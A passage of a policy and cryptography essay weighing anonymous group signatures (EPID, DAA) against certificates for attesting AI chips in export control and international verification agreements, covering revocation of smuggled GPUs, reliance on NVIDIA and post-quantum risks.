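Several proposals for AI chips already include some privacy protections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and signs claims about the chip's work. These processors could combine detailed claims from many devices into a single statement, for example that training a model used less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the exact amount. If somebody tampered with an enclosure, it would erase the signing key.

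This hides what the chips did, but no published proposal for AI chips seems to use unlinkable signatures to hide which chip signed as well. The case for anonymity therefore rests on what states might demand rather than on a design that anyone is building.

### Who could insist on anonymity

The two positions largely concern different situations. Under export controls, the seller's government sets the conditions, and a foreign buyer can accept them or buy other chips. The government wants to identify the chips and can enforce this through the companies it regulates. Anonymity therefore has little chance in the export market, even if some buyers would like it.

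An agreement between states would give the inspected side real bargaining power, but the same state would also be inspecting its rival. It would want to hide its own chips and count the other side's. Whether the two would settle on anonymity depends partly on what else they want to hide:

| What a state may want to hide | Would unlinkable signatures hide it? |
|---|---|
| Which chip signed | Yes |
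| How many chips it has | Yes, but one chip could then answer for many |
| Where its chips are | Not from a location check, and network addresses may reveal it too |
| Who bought its chips | Partly, since inspectors would have no serial numbers to match with sales records |
| What its chips are computing | No, this depends on what the signed statement includes |

The number of chips is the hardest item, because it may be what the agreement limits. A daily pseudonym, which EPID's designers suggested for film services, would partly solve this. All chips would use the same base on a given day, so each would produce one value of K that day and a different one the next. Inspectors could count the distinct values across all declared sites, and a chip that attested twice in a day would produce the same value both times. They would learn how many chips took part but could not track a chip from one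 day to the next.

Neither pseudonyms nor certificates would reveal a chip that never attests. A state that wanted to exceed a limit would keep some chips out of the count, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared clusters as a problem that signed workload certificates cannot solve. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as manufacturing and sales records. Those records list individual chips, so inspectors might well ask for serial numbers to compare with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that finding chips already in use might depend on self-reporting, intelligence operations and whistleblowers, which are less reliable than fitting a mechanism to every new chip.

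A state would also be a more dangerous attacker than most SGX users, because it would own the chips it was attesting with and could spend years trying to extract their keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats NVIDIA's protections do not cover. If signatures were fully unlinkable, a state could use one extracted key to sign false workload statements for thousands of imaginary chips. With certificates or daily pseudonyms, inspectors would at least notice that one chip seemed to be doing an implausible amount of work.

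An agreement would therefore be more likely to have chips report a combined result than to make each chip anonymous. The chips could identify themselves to a device inside the inspected state, which would release only that result. Intermediaries already hide certificates for phones and servers in a similar way, and the approach would work with the certificates that AI chips have now. But both states would have to trust the device. If they could not agree on one, a group signature would have an advantage it never had in commercial use, because it protects a chip's identity without a trusted intermediary.

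### Whether verifiers can work without the manufacturer

Customers wanted to verify SGX quotes without going through Intel, and rival states would have a much stronger reason to avoid depending on an American chip company. Rival states using NVIDIA's chips couldn't currently avoid that dependence. A customer can run the verification software locally, but it still relies on NVIDIA's services for reference values and certificate status, according to Intel's guide to GPU attestation.

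This is mostly an inconvenience for a cloud customer, but an international inspector would have to tell NVIDIA the serial number of each chip under inspection and trust its answer. The US government might pressure NVIDIA to hand over its records, or to revoke chips for political reasons.

The operator could request the status of its own chips each day and pass NVIDIA's signed answers to the inspector, who then wouldn't need to contact NVIDIA. The inspector would have to accept answers up to a day old, without the fresh random number that a verifier can include in its own request. NVIDIA would still see the serial numbers. If NVIDIA published a complete revocation list, inspectors could check chips without revealing to NVIDIA which ones, even if the chips' signatures weren't anonymous.

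Anonymous signatures would not make the inspectors more dependent on NVIDIA either. An EPID verifier needs only the group public key and the revocation lists. Brickell and Li allowed an organisation other than the issuer to manage revocation. The two states could run that organisation jointly and require approval from both for each new entry, so that neither could secretly use the signature list to search for a particular chip.

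The states would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept copies of the chips' secrets. In theory, EPID's join protocol prevents this, but Swami's doubts about Intel's key backups show how hard it is for outsiders to check. A rival state would probably want to examine the chips and their firmware before relying on their anonymity. So for verification without the manufacturer, the choice between anonymous and identifiable signatures matters less than whether the manufacturer publishes its data and allows outside inspection.

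### Ten thousand diverted chips

Under EPID, Intel would revoke only keys that had been extracted. Export enforcement would need a different rule. A smuggled GPU is genuine and its key has not been extracted, but enforcers may want others to stop trusting it because of where it is.

Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 GPUs. That number is realistic, since AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Suppose also that the GPUs all use EPID and belong to one group, and that each has one entry on the signature revocation list. An honest chip has to compute three exponentiations per entry, or two with batched proofs, so the list would add 20,000 to 30,000 exponentiations to every attestation.

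| Method | Work for each honest chip | Work for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| EPID signature list | 30,004 exponentiations | 20,003 exponentiations and one pairing |
| EPID signature list, batched | 20,004 exponentiations | 10,003 exponentiations and one pairing |
| CRL | One ordinary signature, whatever the list's length | One ordinary signature check and one lookup |

A verifier that sorted the CRL by serial number would need at most 14 comparisons to check whether a certificate was on it. The CRL would also need only one entry per GPU, because NVIDIA fuses the device key into the hardware and a firmware update doesn't change it.

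Whether the EPID figures are a serious problem depends on the hardware and on how often chips attest. At 10 milliseconds per entry, the upper figure in EPID's original slides, a chip would need 100 seconds for a list of 10,000 entries. If a modern processor took a tenth of a millisecond per exponentiation, 30,000 exponentiations would take three seconds, although the small security processor inside a GPU might be slower. At a rough guess of 100 bytes each, 10,000 proofs would also add a megabyte to a signature that is 257 bytes when the list is empty.

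A delay of three seconds, or even 100, might be acceptable for a check that happens once at startup, but it would be far too slow for a ping that has to return within milliseconds. The chip could instead use its anonymous signature in advance to certify a temporary ordinary key, then answer pings with that key. Casey and colleagues' prototype for cars used DAA in much the same way.

Anonymous attestation would be harder to sustain with smuggling on the scale that Tavenner reports. If all 450,000 smuggled chips were in one group, each honest chip would need up to 1.35 million exponentiations per attestation. That would take more than two minutes even at the faster speed, and the proofs would take up about 45 megabytes.

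To put a diverted chip on the signature list, enforcers would first need one of its signatures and would have to know that it came from a diverted chip. They would get no signatures from a smuggled GPU that never attests to an outsider. The private-key list would not help either, because nobody has extracted the key. Under a certificate system, enforcers could revoke all 10,000 GPUs on the day they found the serial numbers in a smuggler's shipping records.

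The manufacturer could solve this by having each GPU sign one message in the factory and storing the signature alongside the GPU's serial number. If the GPU later disappeared, the revocation manager could add the stored signature to the list. The manufacturer could not use the stored signature to recognise the GPU's other signatures, because two signatures with different bases are unlinkable. This would resemble the issuer's revocation method that Brickell and Li dropped in 2010.

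The manufacturer could also shorten the list by putting each buyer's GPUs in a separate group. If all the diverted chips came from one buyer, only that buyer's remaining chips would have to do the extra work. Enforcers could use the group ID to identify which buyer to investigate, but every verifier could also use it to identify the buyer, which a rival state might want to hide.

A zero-knowledge proof that a hidden certificate is valid would handle a revocation list of 10,000 chips much better than EPID does, because proving that the GPU's serial number is not on the list would take only about 28 hashes. So a long revocation list is more of a problem for EPID's method than for anonymous attestation in general.

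Revocation has limited effect on smuggled chips under any of these schemes, because a revoked GPU can still train models for an owner who doesn't require attestation. Revocation matters only if the GPU needs something from a party that checks attestation, such as another company's AI model or the operating licence that Foster wants to require.

The number of diverted chips is a strong argument for using certificates in export control, and the difficulty of listing those chips is a stronger one. An agreement between states might involve far less revocation, because inspectors would mostly be counting chips and checking what work the chips do. Inspectors would still have to revoke extracted keys, and it is hard to tell from the public record on SGX how many keys a determined state could extract.

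### Post-quantum signatures

Makers of AI chips will have to change their attestation systems anyway, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both EPID and ECDSA, which the sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* uses. The change has become more urgent. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to complete the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027 after finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether ECDSA or EPID is affected.

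A chip maker that wants ordinary post-quantum signatures can use ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, which NIST, the US standards agency, issued as standards in August 2024. Cryptographers have designed post-quantum versions of DAA and EPID, but no standards body seems to have adopted one. A company that wanted post-quantum anonymous attestation would have to pick a research design and persuade chip makers and verifiers to support it. A similar lack of agreement helped keep DAA out of use.

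Quantum computers would also threaten EPID's anonymity. Brickell and Li's proof of anonymity assumes that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, but a quantum computer could solve it by calculating a chip's secret f from the B and K in any signature. An inspector who had stored years of signatures could then sort them by chip and count the fleet. Nobody could restore the anonymity of signatures that a rival had already collected. Certificates have no equivalent problem, because verifiers can stop accepting ECDSA signatures once somebody can forge them.

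The inspector could sort the signatures without learning which physical chip made each one, because the join protocol does not reveal f even to someone with unlimited computing power. The factory file that would make smuggled chips easier to revoke would remove this last protection, because anyone with the file could calculate f for each serial number and identify the chip that made each stored signature. A state that expected its rival to have a quantum computer within the life of an agreement should therefore not accept EPID, with or without the file.

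AI chips could attest anonymously without a new kind of signature in the chip. Some zero-knowledge proof systems rely mainly on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers if the hashes are long enough. An operator could use one of these systems to prove that its GPU has a valid ML-DSA certificate without showing the certificate. The chip maker could then use a standard signature for all its customers, and states or companies that wanted anonymity could add the proof in software. Checking an ML-DSA signature inside such a proof takes much more computation than checking it directly, but an operator would need to do it only when a chip attests to an outsider.
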